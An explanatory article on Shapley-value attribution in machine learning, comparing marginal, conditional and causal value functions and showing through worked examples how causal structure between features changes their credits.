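# Root-cause and causal-effect attribution in machine learning

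## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to its inputs?

Attribution methods in machine learning divide a result among the variables that led to it. The result may be a trained model's output, such as a credit score or a demand forecast, or a real-world event, such as a server outage or a bad month of sales. The method gives each variable one number, which is its share of the credit or blame. Part of the demand for such numbers comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the "right to explanation" in European data protection rules and the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit.

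Dividing a prediction among its input variables is fairly easy when the variables are unrelated, but they usually are related. For example, season affects temperature, and both affect how many people rent bicycles, so one could attribute a forecast of few rentals on a cold January day to the month, to the cold, or partly to each. The right division depends on what one wants to know and on which variable influences which.

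Take models first. A model f receives a list of inputs, or features, with values x, and returns a prediction f(x). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define attribution by comparison with the average prediction:

f(x) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φᵢ is the credit of feature i, which can be negative. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, give an example from a model of daily bicycle rentals. For one day in their data, the sum starts from an average of 4,537 rentals. The credits are −2,049 for the long-run trend, −1,018 and +87 for the two variables that encode the time of year, −435 for humidity, −244 for temperature, −226 for "feels like" temperature, and +211 for wind speed. Adding these to the average gives a prediction of about 863 rentals.

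The credit a feature gets depends on what its value is compared with. In a linear model, crediting each feature with its coefficient times its value compares it with zero, which is often an arbitrary choice. Chen and colleagues show two versions of one model that differ only in whether 0 or 1 stands for male. The two versions make identical predictions, but the same man's gender gets a credit of 0 in one and −10 in the other. Measuring against the average instead gives the same credit in both versions.

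### Shapley values

Most methods in this field borrow their arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the earnings of a cooperative game among its players, given the total v(S) that each group S of players would earn without the others. Suppose a firm earns 10 without employees A and B, 14 with only A, 12 with only B, and 20 with both. If A arrives first, A adds 4 and B then adds 6. If B arrives first, B adds 2 and A then adds 8. Averaged over the two orders, A contributes 6 and B contributes 4, and these averages are their Shapley values.

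With n players the same average is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in the group. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the fraction of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley values are the only division that satisfies all four of the following conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the whole gain (6 + 4 = 20 − 10). Linearity requires a weighted sum of two games to give the same weighted sum of their credits, so the credits for an average of two models are the average of their credits. The null player condition gives no credit to a player who adds nothing to any group. Symmetry gives equal credit to two players who would add the same amount to every group containing neither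 of them. Efficiency alone is a weak condition because it holds within each single order, where the successive gains telescope to the whole gain. An average over only some of the orders is therefore still efficient, but it does not guarantee symmetry, which asymmetric Shapley values give up by design.

These are conditions on the game v, not on the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. Suppose the first equals 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%. For the input (2, 2), the credits are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats the two features identically. This is not an error, because the credits measure each feature's contribution to the departure from the average prediction, and 2 is closer to the first feature's average of 1.9 than to the second's average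 of 1.5.

### Running a model with a feature missing

A model needs a value for every input, so it cannot run with some of them missing. Applying Shapley's formula to a model therefore requires a rule, called the value function, that defines v(S) when S contains only some of the features. The simplest rule takes the missing values from one fixed reference case, but that case can be hard to choose. For example, the average person in a dataset may be half male and half female. Most methods instead fill in the missing values many times with values from the data and average the resulting predictions.

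We also have to decide which part of the data these values should come from. If the known feature is "January", filling in a temperature from July seems odd, but whether it is odd depends on why January and cold go together.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an illustration:

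- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter pressed
- how well the meat is cooked = flame × meat on the grill

If the gas is connected, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on (each coded as 1), and the knob is at 3, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. In most real systems, the listed causes don't fully determine the outcome, so each equation usually also includes a noise term for the rest. Blöbaum, Götz and colleagues (2022), in *DoWhy-GCM*, give a simple form, Y = g(X) + N, where N is the noise. If g is known, the noise in a single observation is Y − g(X). The graph, the equation and the noise distribution together determine a variable's mechanism, the rule that gives its distribution from its direct causes.

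An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the variable's own equation with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. If somebody pours kerosene on the grill and lights a low flame with a match, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. By contrast, an onlooker who sees a low flame and knows that the igniter works normally can conclude that the gas is low. The effects of an intervention travel only down the arrows, but an observation can give information about variables in both directions.

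Larger graphs are built from three small patterns. In a chain, A → B → C, and under a common cause, A ← B → C, the two end variables are generally dependent but become independent once B is fixed. With a common effect, A → B ← C, the end variables are independent but generally become dependent once B is fixed. For example, gas level and igniter may be unrelated, but someone who sees no flame and knows that the igniter was on can infer that there is no gas. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in *Causal Inference* that the chain and the common cause imply the same independences, so observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. The arrows therefore have to be drawn partly from outside knowledge.

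In practice, observing an input and setting it give different results when a common cause affects both the input and the outcome. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to join, and they are also more likely to find work whether or not they join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 people are motivated, and that 400 of them enrol, compared with 100 of the others. Motivated people find a job 80% of the time with training and 70% without it, while the others do so 40% and 30% of the time. The programme therefore raises everyone's chances by ten percentage points.

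Among the 500 people who enrol, 320 + 40 = 360 find a job, so E[Y | X = 1], the average outcome among those observed to enrol, is 0.72. If the programme enrolled all 1,000, then 400 + 200 = 600 would find a job, so E[Y | do(X = 1)] is 0.60. Without training, the corresponding figures are 0.38 and 0.50. The employment rate is 34 points higher among enrollees than among everyone else, and 24 of those points are due to motivation. The observed and interventional averages differ only because the first weights motivated people by their share among enrollees (80%) and the second by their share of the population (50%).

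### Three ways to fill in what is missing

Write K for the features in the group S, k for their values in the case at hand, and M for the missing features. The three main value functions all average the prediction f(k, M) over possible values of M. They differ in the distribution from which M comes:

- marginal: v(S) = E[f(k, M)] with M from P(M)
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(k, M)] with M from P(M | K = k)
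- causal: v(S) = E[f(k, M)] with M from P(M | do(K = k))

The marginal rule combines the known values with the remaining values from a randomly chosen record, even if that combination never occurs. The conditional rule uses only combinations that occur, which makes it harder to estimate because few records match, for example, a person who is 5.879 feet tall (an example from Chen and colleagues). The causal rule includes the known features' real-world effects on the missing ones but does not change the known features' causes.

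A toy model shows how much these can differ. It predicts bicycle rentals, in hundreds, starting from 0 and adding 10 if the day is in the summer half of the year and 20 if it is warm. Half of all days are summer days, and 90% of those are warm, compared with 10% of winter days. The average prediction is 15. The prediction for a warm summer day is 30, so there is a difference of 15 to divide between season and warmth.

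| | Marginal | Conditional | Causal (season → temperature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| v(season known) | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| v(temperature known) | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| v(both known) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Credit to season | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Credit to temperature | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The causal column matches the conditional one when only the season is known, because making it summer raises the chance of warmth just as much as learning that it is summer. It matches the marginal one when only the temperature is known, because heating the air does not change the date. Reversing the arrow would change the causal credits.

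If warm days were equally common in both halves of the year, all three columns would match the first. More generally, when features are independent, P(M | K = k) is just P(M). The causal rule of Heskes and colleagues draws each missing feature from its distribution given its direct causes, which is also its overall distribution when the features are mutually independent and have no hidden common causes. Conversely, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the marginal and conditional value functions agree only under mutual independence, which is rare in real datasets.

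Heskes and colleagues also prove that the causal rule contains the other two as special cases. It reduces to the marginal rule if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and to the conditional rule if the features all influence one another. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the marginal or the conditional rule describes a model better. The answer depends on whether a feature that the model never uses can deserve credit.

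### The trouble with "interventional"

Many authors call marginal Shapley values "interventional", although the marginal formula contains no do-operator. The name rests on a distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw between the real features of an object and the numbers fed into the model. Typing a different temperature into the model does not change the season in the next field. An intervention on one input therefore leaves the other inputs at their overall distribution, and P(M | do(K = k)) becomes P(M). Heskes and colleagues are concerned with the real season and the real temperature, and they chose the word "causal" because "interventional" already had this other meaning.

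Papers use "interventional" both for methods that need causal structure and for methods that don't. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal formula "interventional" and describes it as the most common choice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) likewise applies the word to a method that needs no causal graph. In *Shapley Sets* (2023), by contrast, "interventional" attributions require the causal structure of the real phenomenon. Conditional values are also called "observational".

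Software adds to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which made the approach popular, defined its values with the conditional formula but proposed an estimation method that computes the marginal one, as Jullum and colleagues point out. In the documentation of SHAP, the package that grew out of that work, "interventional" is a setting for tree-based models that needs a background dataset. Since version 0.47, the default uses this setting if the user supplies that dataset and otherwise follows the training counts stored in the trees, so the same command can return two kinds of attribution. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" because it avoids the ambiguity. Here too, marginal, conditional and causal refer to the three rules above, whatever word a source uses.

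### A model, an outcome or an event

The attributions so far explain a model's output rather than a real outcome. This is true even of causal Shapley values, which account for real-world causation between the features but still divide up f(x). Suppose a model of the job-training data uses enrolment as its only feature, and predicts 0.72 for an enrollee against an average of 0.55. Every version of the Shapley value then attributes the full difference of 17 percentage points to enrolment. This is correct for the model but a poor account of the labour market, where enrolling everyone would raise employment from 55% to 60%.

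Do-Shapley values are meant to measure the second figure. They replace the prediction with the real outcome Y, so that v(S) = E[Y | do(K = k)], and in the example they credit enrolment with 5 points. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to real-world processes that researchers cannot query as they would a model. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing feature attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation when stakes are high.

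Explaining a single abnormal event requires a different kind of attribution. Suppose the gas supply to the grill is disconnected while the knob is at 3, the igniter is on and the meat is in place. The gas level, the flame and the meat are now all abnormal. But the flame and the meat still follow their usual equations, given that there is no gas. Only the connection became abnormal on its own, so it is the root cause, the variable where the deviation began. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) formalizes this with the conditional outlier, a value that is unusual even given the variable's direct causes.

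Questions about a single event can also have different answers from questions about averages. Wang and colleagues describe a bettor who will win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. The bettor says heads, and the coin lands tails. Saying tails is no better than saying heads on average, but on this occasion it would have won $10,000. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on that occasion, so it holds the noise, which includes how the coin landed, at its actual value.

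## Should a feature that the model never uses receive credit?

Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ most clearly when a feature is in the data but has no effect on the model's output. Marginal values always give such a feature zero credit. Conditional values usually give it some credit if it carries information about a feature the model uses. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which answer is right.

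Janzing and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with an example that has two features, x₁ and x₂. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model returns the first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so its average prediction is 1/2. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1, and the difference of 1/2 from the average has to be divided between the two features.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
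|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x₁ known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ known) | 1/2 | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Credit to x₂ | 0 | 1/4 |

The two rules differ only when x₂ alone is known. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the expected prediction under the conditional rule is 1. The marginal rule still draws x₁ from its overall distribution, so the expected prediction stays at 1/2. Under the conditional rule, whichever feature is added first therefore receives the whole 1/2 and the other receives nothing, so each averages 1/4 over the two orders.

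The features need not be exact copies. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional credit of the first feature is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If the model doesn't use the first feature, β₁ is 0, but that feature still receives a credit of ρβ₂x₁/2. For example, if β₂ is 10, the correlation ρ is 0.8 and both features are one standard deviation above average, the unused feature receives 4 and the used one receives 6. With marginal values, they would receive 0 and 10.

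The same thing happens with real data. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of diabetes patients. Seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, yet conditional Shapley values gave them credit.

### The axioms constrain the game, not the model

Giving x₂ credit is consistent with the Shapley axioms. The null player condition gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to the game v, but x₂ does add something in the conditional game, because adding it to an empty group raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1. The credit instead violates a separate requirement, not guaranteed by Shapley's theorem, that an input which never changes f should get no credit. Sundararajan and Najmi call this requirement "dummy", and Janzing and colleagues call it "sensitivity".

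Conditional credits can also move in the opposite direction to the model's output. Sundararajan and Najmi take the model 100x + y and data in which the (x, y) pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. The output rises with y, but when x is 1, the conditional credit of y falls from about +16 at y = 0 to about −8 at y = 1. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so it is a sign of a high prediction.

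Their third complaint is that conditional credits for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the credits. Whether they differ depends on which features count as players. In their example, one model is y² and the other is x. The case to explain is x = y = 5, which is very rare; otherwise x is 1, and y is 1 or 2 equally often. If each model's game includes only the feature it uses, y gets 22.5 from the first model and nothing from the second, but 13.25 from their sum. If both features play in both games, y gets 11.25 and 2, which do add up to 13.25. Including both features therefore preserves linearity, but it also gives x credit for y², a model that doesn't use x.

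Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness of Shapley values, which people often cite as the reason to use them, does little to settle which attribution method to choose. Each value function has its own unique Shapley values, and the published methods they catalogue use several value functions. Some researchers retrain the model on every subset of features. Others use the conditional rule, the marginal rule or a single reference case, and some draw each missing feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the missing features.

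These choices can change the total to be divided as well as each feature's share. Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and the second feature is again a copy of the first. The model's average output is 1/2 over real records but 1/4 when the features are drawn separately. For the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, the total to be divided is therefore 1/2 with real records and 3/4 with separate draws. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the version with separate draws as the clearest, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

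Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference case. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy demand and two further conditions: a change of units must not affect the credits, and if the model's output increases with a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its credit. The user has to choose the reference case, which can be useful. For a rejected loan applicant, a reference case of the same age keeps age out of the explanation and leaves only things the applicant could change.

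### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues don't rest their case on the dummy demand alone. They argue that a model is itself a small causal system, in which the inputs cause the output, and that attribution should measure effects within that system. The argument has four steps:

1. Separate each real feature from the input field that normally copies it.
2. Draw the causal graph. Each real feature has an arrow to its own field, and every field has an arrow to the output. The real features may influence one another or share hidden causes, but no arrow runs from one field to another.
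3. Intervene on the fields in the group S by overwriting them with the values k. This cuts the arrows from the real features into those fields. The remaining fields still copy their real features, so they keep their usual joint distribution, including the correlations among them.
4. Average the output. The result is E[f(k, M)] with M drawn from P(M), which is the marginal value function.

These steps don't use the arrows among the real features, so the conclusion holds for any real-world graph. In the example, overwriting the second field with 1 in every record leaves the average output at 1/2. The second field has no effect on the program, and marginal values give it no credit.

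By this reasoning, Janzing and colleagues hold that the marginal values in the SHAP software are the right quantity, although the usual view is that they only approximate the conditional ones. A better estimate of the conditional values would, they argue, make the software worse. The result does not establish what causes what outside the model. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: a higher figure for ice cream sales can raise a model's prediction of drownings, but ice cream does not cause drownings.

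Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of value on linear models. They took the correct credit of feature j to be its coefficient times its deviation from the average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), because these terms add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They first simulated correlated Gaussian features, with a coefficient of zero for one of three features in one set-up and for three of ten in the other. They then used 10,299 records of human activity from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four of the 561 variables at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and calculated both kinds of value for one record. Marginal values came closer to the correct credit, and in the simulations they were most precise for the features with a coefficient of zero.

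The marginal method was almost certain to match the benchmark in these tests. In a linear model, adding feature j to any group changes the marginal value function by exactly αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), so the benchmark is itself the marginal Shapley value. The method's only errors come from estimating averages on a sample. The tests show how much the two kinds of value can differ, but the evidence that the marginal kind is correct has to come from the causal argument.

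### The objection from impossible inputs

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position in 2019 and developed better estimates of the conditional distribution, the kind of "improvement" that Janzing and colleagues warned against. One of their methods treats the features as jointly Gaussian, and another gives more weight to records close to the known values.

The main reason to prefer conditional values is that marginal ones require the model's output for inputs that cannot occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data in which the known feature may be "never married" while the randomly drawn one is "husband". *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model whose third input is always the product of the first two, so keeping the first two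 and drawing the third at random almost always produces an impossible input. The model's training data contained no such inputs, so its output for them depends largely on how it happens to extrapolate, but that output is still used to compute the credits.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the set of combinations of feature values that actually occur. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. Because the first five features make a record an outlier, they should get the five largest credits.

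Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often. The test also favours conditional values, because it defines the right answer by the correlations in the data. But the marginal errors have an identifiable source. Mixing two normal records often produces a record with an unusual combination of features, which the detector flags as an outlier, so the marginal calculation creates some of the outliers it is supposed to explain.

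In their second experiment, on discrimination, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Then they trained it further, with a penalty for any change in output when only the "sex" field changed. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The new network's marginal credit for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional credits of the two networks were similar.

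Whether zero credit is wrong here depends on what an auditor is looking for. The new network barely responds to the "sex" field, but its predictions differ between men and women about as much as before, presumably through fields such as marital status and relationship. An auditor worried about stand-ins for a protected feature, as when lenders use a neighbourhood in place of race, would want the conditional credit. Sundararajan and Najmi worry instead that an auditor could see conditional credit for a protected feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

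The copied-feature example has the same ambiguity. The formulas x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical predictions for every record that can occur. Yet for the input (1, 1), the marginal credits are 1/2 and 0 for the first formula, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and 1/4 each for the third. Conditional values give each feature 1/4 in all three cases. The dispute is mainly over whether to explain a formula's behaviour on all inputs, including those that never occur, as marginal values do, or only its behaviour on real data, as conditional values do.

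Frye and colleagues give a positive argument for the second kind of explanation. If a model predicts as well as possible, its conditional values show how much each feature helps to predict the outcome. They tested this with a model that used ten yes-or-no features from a drug-use survey to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained another 1,024 models, one for every subset of the features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values.

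Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by the model, and that it can often be at least partly remedied. This is plausible for sparse data but less convincing for exact copies, because collecting more records will never produce one in which the two features differ.

The problem also allows deliberate deception. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the mixed records that SHAP uses, so that the explanations look fair. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but leaves out unrealistic inputs. Its tests used classifiers that depended only on race for realistic inputs but behaved differently on other inputs. The restricted values gave race the largest credit for most of 500 records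 and never ranked an unrelated column first. Both the ordinary marginal values and the conditional values in the comparison ranked an unrelated column first more often than race, so switching to conditional values is not a sure protection in practice.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers another compromise by changing the dummy demand itself. A feature is guaranteed zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability of the input depends on it. The credits then add up to a difference in predictions multiplied by the probability density of the input, which is harder to interpret than the usual difference in predictions.

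### Neither choice is free of problems

Kumar and colleagues call the decision a "catch-22". They accept the objection about impossible inputs but find the conditional rule no better, partly because it is hard to compute. With d features there are 2ᵈ groups, and each needs its own conditional distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi show how the most direct estimate, which averages the predictions for all records that match the known values, can fail when data are sparse. If no other record shares any of a person's exact values, any one feature identifies the person, so every feature gets the same credit whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make the credits of body mass index and sex identical. Averaging over nearby records avoids this, but the credits then depend on how close a record must be to count as nearby.

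A more basic difficulty is that conditional credits depend on which features one includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the total credit is 3/4, and each feature gets 3/8. Suppose we then add a feature C that is a copy of B. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, A gets 5/12, and B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions are the same, but A's credit has risen, and B and C together have less than B had alone. If B were a protected feature and C an innocuous one that happened to match it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different numbers only because one included C.

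Marginal values avoid this problem as long as the model ignores C. The SHAP setting that relies on the training counts stored in trees also avoids it, though by accident. Kumar and colleagues point out that the trees hold no information about features they never split on, so this setting cannot credit those features. Its results are therefore not fully conditional, and Frye and colleagues found them to roughly follow the marginal values in the drug-use data.

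Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance and advise using them only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Others use marginal values when the explanation should be "true to the model" and conditional values when it should be "true to the data".

### What "irrelevant" means

Recent work has shifted from choosing a formula to defining the question it should answer. Sarpong and Commey write that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each is correct for its own definition of a missing feature. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes this more precise by asking what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. It distinguishes several definitions, which disagree even about the copied feature. If the real outcome, like the prediction, always equals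 x₁, the definitions give the following results.

| A feature is irrelevant if… | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| the model's formula does not depend on it | relevant | irrelevant |
| it is statistically independent of the outcome | relevant | relevant |
| it adds no information once the other features are known | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| the best possible model without it is just as accurate | irrelevant | irrelevant |
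| setting it in the real world would not change the outcome | depends on the causal graph | depends on the causal graph |

In this example, marginal Shapley values follow the first row and conditional ones follow the second. Neither follows the third or fourth row, under which one could drop either feature but not both. Raskutti and colleagues also identify conditions under which the first and third definitions agree, mainly that the features fully determine the outcome and that no feature is redundant given the others. Copied features violate the second condition.

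The null player condition gives zero credit to a feature the model never uses, but a feature with zero credit may still matter, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel. A simpler case is a linear model, where a feature at its average value gets a marginal credit of zero, however large its coefficient.

Rozenfeld, by contrast, thinks the conditional side is wrong. He notes that with two features, each feature's conditional credit is the average of its credits under the two causal directions. If x₁ causes x₂ and all the credit goes to the earlier cause, x₁ gets 1/2 and x₂ gets nothing. If x₂ causes x₁, the credits are reversed. Conditional values give each feature 1/4 whichever one is the cause, and even if neither is and a hidden common cause produces the correlation. He concludes that conditional values treat correlation as causation and that nobody should use them with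 correlated features.

The arithmetic is right, but the result follows directly from averaging over the two orders in which the features can join. It is an objection to conditional values only if someone reads them as causal effects rather than as a measure of information. Marginal values can also misstate real-world effects. If x₂ determines x₁, changing x₂ in the world would change every prediction, but x₂ would still get zero marginal credit because the program never uses it.

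## Why does the direction of causation between features change their credit?

Heskes and colleagues designed causal Shapley values for features like this one, which the model ignores but which influence something the model uses. They wanted to credit each feature with its total effect on the prediction, including any effect through other features. A feature has an effect through another feature only if it causes that other feature. Two analysts explaining the same prediction of the same model with the same data can therefore get different credits because they disagree about which features cause which.

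In *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, an early version of the work, Sijben (2020) agrees with Janzing and colleagues that one should set features rather than observe them. But she wants to know how the real features affect the output, so she keeps the causal arrows between them.

### Four structures behind the same data

The central example of Heskes and colleagues is a linear model that ignores the first of its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = βx₂. Both features average 0, and among cases with X₁ = x₁, X₂ averages αx₁. If β = 2 and α = 0.5, the prediction for a case with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3 is 6. The average prediction is 0, so there are 6 points to divide between the features. Among cases with x₁ = 4, the average of X₂ is 2, so x₂ is 1 higher in this case than expected given x₁.

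Four causal structures could explain why the features are correlated:

- Chain: X₁ causes X₂. For example, X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals.
- Fork: X₂ causes X₁. Now X₂ is the season and X₁ the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone.
- Confounder: a hidden common cause produces both. X₁ is obesity, X₂ is sleep apnoea, a genetic predisposition raises the risk of each, and the model predicts hours of sleep.
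- Cycle: each feature influences the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea may in fact do.

Heskes and colleagues construct the four causal models to produce the same joint distribution of X₁ and X₂. Choosing between them therefore requires outside knowledge, which is sometimes insufficient. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States that considered three plausible partial graphs.

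### How the arrow enters the calculation

With two features, the value function has four entries, and three of them are the same under every rule. The expected prediction is 0 when neither feature is known. It is 6 when x₂ is known, with or without x₁, because x₂ alone determines the output. Only the entry for x₁ alone can differ between rules, and it equals twice the expected value of X₂ under the rule used.

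Neither the marginal rule nor the conditional rule uses the causal arrows. The marginal rule fills in X₂ without using x₁, so the expected X₂ stays at 0 and the entry is 0. The conditional rule averages X₂ over cases with X₁ = 4, which gives 2, so the entry is 4.

The causal rule asks what would happen to X₂ if somebody set X₁ to 4:

- In the chain, X₂ responds. Its average moves to 2, and the entry is 4.
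- In the fork, setting X₁ cuts the arrow that comes from X₂ and leaves X₂ alone. X₂ still averages 0, and the entry is 0.
- With a confounder, setting X₁ cuts its tie to the hidden cause, which goes on influencing X₂ as before. The entry is again 0.
- In the cycle, X₂ responds to the new X₁ and settles at its usual average for that value, so the entry is 4.

The rest is Shapley's averaging. If x₁ joins first, it receives the open entry and x₂ receives what remains of the 6 points. If x₂ joins first, it receives all 6 and x₁ receives nothing. An entry of 0 therefore gives credits of 0 and 6 in both orders. An entry of 4 gives 4 and 2 in one order and 0 and 6 in the other, for an average of 2 and 4. A method that allows only the order with x₁ first stops at 4 and 2. There are no other possibilities:

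| Result | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx₂ | 0 and 6 |
| Evenly split | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ | 2 and 4 |
| Root cause | αβx₁ | βx₂ − αβx₁ | 4 and 2 |

αβx₁, here 4 points, is the part of the prediction that one could have expected from x₁ alone. The three results differ only in whether this part goes to X₂, to both features equally, or to X₁. The other 2 points reflect how far x₂ exceeds its expected value, and always go to X₂.

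Each method yields the following result in each structure:

| Method | Chain (X₁ → X₂) | Fork (X₂ → X₁) | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | direct only | direct only | direct only | direct only |
| Conditional, symmetric | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split | evenly split |
| Conditional, asymmetric | root cause | direct only | evenly split | evenly split |
| Causal, symmetric | evenly split | direct only | direct only | evenly split |
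| Causal, asymmetric | root cause | direct only | direct only | evenly split |

The marginal and symmetric conditional values in the first two rows are the same in all four structures, so they cannot show which way causation runs. Symmetric causal values give X₁ credit only in the chain and the cycle, the two structures where changing X₁ would change the prediction.

The asymmetric rows use only the orders that put causes before their effects, an approach that Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed in 2019. In the chain, x₁ must come first, which gives 4 and 2 under both the conditional and the causal rule. In the fork, x₂ must come first, which gives 0 and 6. Here the asymmetric conditional version gives the causal answer even though it uses only conditioning, because it excludes the order in which conditioning would give a misleading result.

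With a confounder or a cycle, neither feature precedes the other, so both orders count and each asymmetric method gives the same result as its symmetric counterpart. The conditional version then splits the credit evenly in both structures, even though setting X₁ would have no effect in the confounded case, whereas the causal version distinguishes the two structures. Restricting the orders therefore adds some causal information, but it doesn't explain why two features are correlated when neither comes first. It can also make credits jump when someone adds an arrow of zero strength.

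### Models that use both features

In the chain, symmetric conditional and symmetric causal values agree in the table only because this model ignores X₁. Their agreement does not show that conditional values are safe whenever causation runs from X₁ to X₂.

Suppose the model is x₁ + 2x₂ instead, and that X₁ also averages half of x₂ among cases with a given x₂. The prediction for the same case is then 10. In their supplement, Heskes and colleagues derive general formulas for linear models, which give these symmetric credits:

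| | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, any structure | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional, any structure | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Causal, chain | 6 | 4 |
| Causal, fork | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| Causal, confounder | 4 | 6 |
| Causal, cycle | 5.25 | 4.75 |

The causal credits now differ across all four structures, and which feature ranks first also depends on the structure. In the chain, the conditional rule is wrong when only x₂ is known, because it treats x₂ as evidence about X₁, whereas setting X₂ would not change X₁. This error had no effect before because the model's output did not depend on X₁.

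The same thing happens in a worked example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), with three variables in a chain, X → M → Y. A model that predicts Y from X and M uses only M, and both the conditional and the causal rule credit each feature with 0.25. A model that predicts M from X and Y uses both. The causal rule then credits X with 0.375 and Y with 0.125, while the conditional rule credits them with about 0.31 and 0.19. Observing Y provides information about X, so the conditional rule assigns Y some of the credit that the causal rule assigns to X.

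### Direct and indirect parts

Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's credit into a direct part, which comes from the model's own use of the feature, and an indirect part, which comes from the feature's influence on other features. Suppose the features K already have their values k, feature i is about to join, and M stands for the features still missing. The split compares three expected predictions:

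- before: E[f(k, Xᵢ, M)] with Xᵢ and M from P(Xᵢ, M | do(K = k))
- halfway: E[f(k, xᵢ, M)] with M from P(M | do(K = k))
- after: E[f(k, xᵢ, M)] with M from P(M | do(K = k, Xᵢ = xᵢ))

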